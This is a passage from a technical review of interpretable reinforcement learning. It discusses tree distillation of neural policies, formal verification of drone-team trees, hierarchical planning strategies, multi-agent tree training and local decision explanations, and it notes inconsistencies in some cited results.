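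There is less evidence that small trees need more data. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary imitation trees for teams of agents and found that more samples barely improved them. Overall, the evidence suggests that the main problem for trees on hard tasks is their size and form. The evidence for this is weaker for neural students, which can represent their teachers more easily and may just need more training.

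*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind the 40,000-student comparison, reported tree programs that matched their teachers. This seems to conflict with the results above, but those programs used oblique questions about meaningful features, and the claim concerns selected programs, not an average over thousands. Ringer and Tokic built their trees with that paper's distillation method and still found large gaps on two of the robots.

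Methods that work without a teacher also have trouble scaling because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the number of possible trees grows extremely fast with depth. With ten possible questions and four actions, there are 160 trees with one question, 256,000 full trees with two levels of questions, and about 655 billion with three.

Training a decision tree by trial and error is also difficult because the tree treats all states that lead to the same leaf identically, so the training resembles learning a task while seeing only part of the state. Kohler, Akrour and Preux tested this in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, using simple tasks for which they knew the best tree. Standard learning methods failed to find that tree, although they consistently succeeded on tasks without hidden information.

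### When a faithful tree is too large to read

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal distilled neural networks that control a team of drones into decision trees. The drones move around a 20-by-20 grid, send each other one of 128 possible messages, and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal trained each drone's tree on 100,000 examples recorded over 1,000 episodes.

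| Most questions on a path | Internal nodes per drone | Action agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not reported | 91.2% |
| 12 | Not reported | 95.4% |
| 15 | About 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | About 4,200 | 98.3% |

Going from 15 to 20 levels added about 2,400 questions per drone and gained 0.4 percentage points. Even at 15 levels, a team of five drones has about 9,000 questions, far too many for anyone to keep in mind.

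The features mattered much more than the extra tree depth. With the 14 numbers that a drone observes, trees of 15 levels reached only 78.2% agreement. Hand-built spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Features about messages brought it to 94.7%, and features about the task to 97.9%. Planner networks that sent lists of continuous numbers instead of fixed message codes were harder to copy, with agreement of about 85% to 86%.

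For verification, the researchers translated the trees into a probabilistic model and used existing software to check it against 18 requirements. The five-drone team met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The team missed the targets for capturing everything in time (43.8%, with 50% required) and for dividing up roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

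These results describe the trees, so the researchers also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, and the safety figures compared differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. The difference was larger for capturing all the targets, which the networks did 48.2% of the time. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks happened close to a collision, which helps explain why their safety results were similar.

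The formal guarantee is much weaker than these tests. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of states, and an episode has H steps, the bound is

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε,

where p is the probability of something bad happening. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network in about 99.9965% of states.

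Larger teams are also harder to verify. The software checks drones in pairs and sums the collision probabilities. Checking took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and almost four hours for seven. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a collision probability of 0.03% per pair would total 1.35%, above the 1% limit. For seven drones, the researchers estimate that modelling errors could add as much as 1.68 percentage points and say the total would still be well below 1%, which can't be right because the error alone could exceed 1%.

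### Choosing a goal before planning the route

AI-Interpret can't look for a readable rule until someone has computed a good clicking policy for it to learn from. A game with 36 nodes, each either hidden or showing one of four values, has 5³⁶ possible states of information, or about 10²⁵. One way to handle a problem this large is to split it up.

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) separates the choice of a goal from the choice of a route. Its planner first looks up the values of possible destinations and picks one, then considers only the nodes on the way there. With M destinations and N nodes on the way to each, it compares about M + N look-ups instead of M × N. For five destinations and 17 nodes each, that is 22 instead of 85.

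| Method | Average time per game, five destinations | Largest game manageable in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy search | 203 seconds | 36 nodes |
| With separate goals and routes | 9.3 seconds | 180 nodes |
| With separate goals and routes, and faster calculations | 0.27 seconds | 540 nodes |
| Simpler method that looks one click ahead | 102 seconds | 180 nodes |
| Simpler method with separate goals and routes | 14.6 seconds | 2,520 nodes |

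The split did not detectably reduce performance in games where destinations varied in value much more than the routes to them. The resulting strategy is easy to describe: check destinations until one is good enough, then plan backwards from it and drop any route with a large loss. The original search found the same kind of strategy, so the strategy wasn't just a product of the split.

The method does worse when the route matters more than the destination. When the destinations varied in value only about a third as much as the routes, measured by standard deviation, it earned 10% less than the original search. In another game, every route to a destination passed through a node with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. A planner that never reconsidered its goal lost an average of 80 points per round, while one that could switch goals after finding bad news gained an average of 51. The second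 planner switches only if its current goal looks worse than the average value of the others, so it can miss a better one.

In a flight-planning game with ten destinations, people who saw demonstrations of the new strategy averaged 204 points per round, compared with 177 for people who only practised. Demonstrations of a strategy for a smaller game, the largest the original search could handle, were no better than practice.

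People found the strategy for the risky game harder to learn. Those who saw demonstrations of goal switching lost an average of 27 points, compared with 103 for those without demonstrations. The planner gained 41 points on the same rounds, so demonstrations alone did not fully teach people its strategy.

### Training a team's trees together

When several agents work together, trees that are good individually may not work well as a team. Suppose two defenders have to cover two targets, and an attacker doesn't know which one is real. If both small trees direct their defenders to the real target, the other is left unguarded and the attacker can tell which one to attack.

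Milani and colleagues' algorithm, MAVIPER, extends VIPER to such teams. It lets the current trees play together and records what the teachers would have done. Each state's weight for agent i is

w_i(s) = E[ Q_i(s, π_i\*(s), b) − min_a Q_i(s, a, b) ],

where b stands for the other agents' actions. This is the loss from agent i's worst action, averaged over what the others might do. MAVIPER then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a question, it predicts which choices the other agents' finished trees will get right, and leaves out training states where too many of them would be wrong. A defender gains little from learning its part of a joint action if its partner won't do the other part.

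In the two-target game, with trees limited to four questions on a path, jointly trained defenders covered both targets in 77% of episodes, averaged over several kinds of attacker. Defenders whose trees VIPER trained separately did so in 33%, and the original networks in about 89%. In most of the jointly trained pairs, the two trees mainly used features of different targets.

The advantage was less consistent in a predator-prey game, and all the teams had only two or three agents. MAVIPER also needs more from the teacher than VIPER does, because the Q-values have to cover combinations of all the agents' actions. Its trees had at most six levels, so each is fairly readable, but to understand the team, a person still has to work out how several trees interact.

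### Explaining one decision at a time

A user who asks about a single decision may not need a description of the whole policy. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain such a decision by asking the planner what it would do in similar states. They measure the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ_numerical |x_j − x′_j| + the number of other factors that differ.

The search starts from the state in question and makes the smallest possible changes, one at a time. If the planner still takes the same action, the search adds the new state to the "robustness region" and continues from that state. If the action changes, the search has reached the region's edge. The explanation consists of this region and the smallest changes that change the action.

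One test of the method used a taxi that collects and delivers passengers. When the trained taxi picked someone up, the region had three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. When the taxi was driving south to a passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained taxi in the same position drove north, away from the passenger, and its region contained only the starting state. Almost any change would have altered that decision, a sign that the taxi had not learned a stable rule.

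This method needs no training data and no access to the network's internals, and it makes no copying errors because every answer comes from the planner itself. But the number of queries grows with the size of the region. If a state has six factors with ten values each, a region could contain a million states. A shorter version of the search stops at the nearest changes that alter the action. The user also has to choose the factors, and some combinations may never occur in the real task. Even an exact list of 125 states isn't a readable explanation until someone notices what the states have in common.

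The drone researchers suggest a similar shortcut for auditing their trees. Instead of reading 1,800 questions, an auditor can follow only the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives a smaller tree of 8 to 15 nodes. This tree is small enough to read, but it covers only collisions and includes any errors the full tree made in copying the network.

### Giving the tree better questions

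A well-chosen feature can replace many questions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour combined the angle θ of a balancing pole with its angular velocity ω into a feature they call "pole urgency":

urgency = θ + K_d ω.

The constant K_d sets how much the velocity counts. Velocity matters because a leaning pole is less urgent to correct if it is already swinging back. An ordinary tree has to test angle and velocity separately, so it needs a series of tests to approximate a rule that depends on their weighted sum, while a tree with the new feature needs only one.

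The researchers also added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the examples included recoveries from near-failures. The resulting tree had at most seven questions on a path and kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes.

The pendulum paper includes no tree trained without the hand-built feature, so the feature's contribution is unknown. The drone study is better evidence that hand-built features help, because it added them in stages. The pendulum paper's safety figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the pole swung to about 0.5 radians on either side but puts the failure limit at about 0.209 radians, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

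Both studies relied on people who understood the task well enough to know which quantities mattered. Choosing those quantities is feasible for a pole or a grid of drones but much harder for a planner that works from camera images. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes using models trained on images and text to find meaningful features automatically. This could save a lot of work, but people would still have to check that each feature measures what it is named for.
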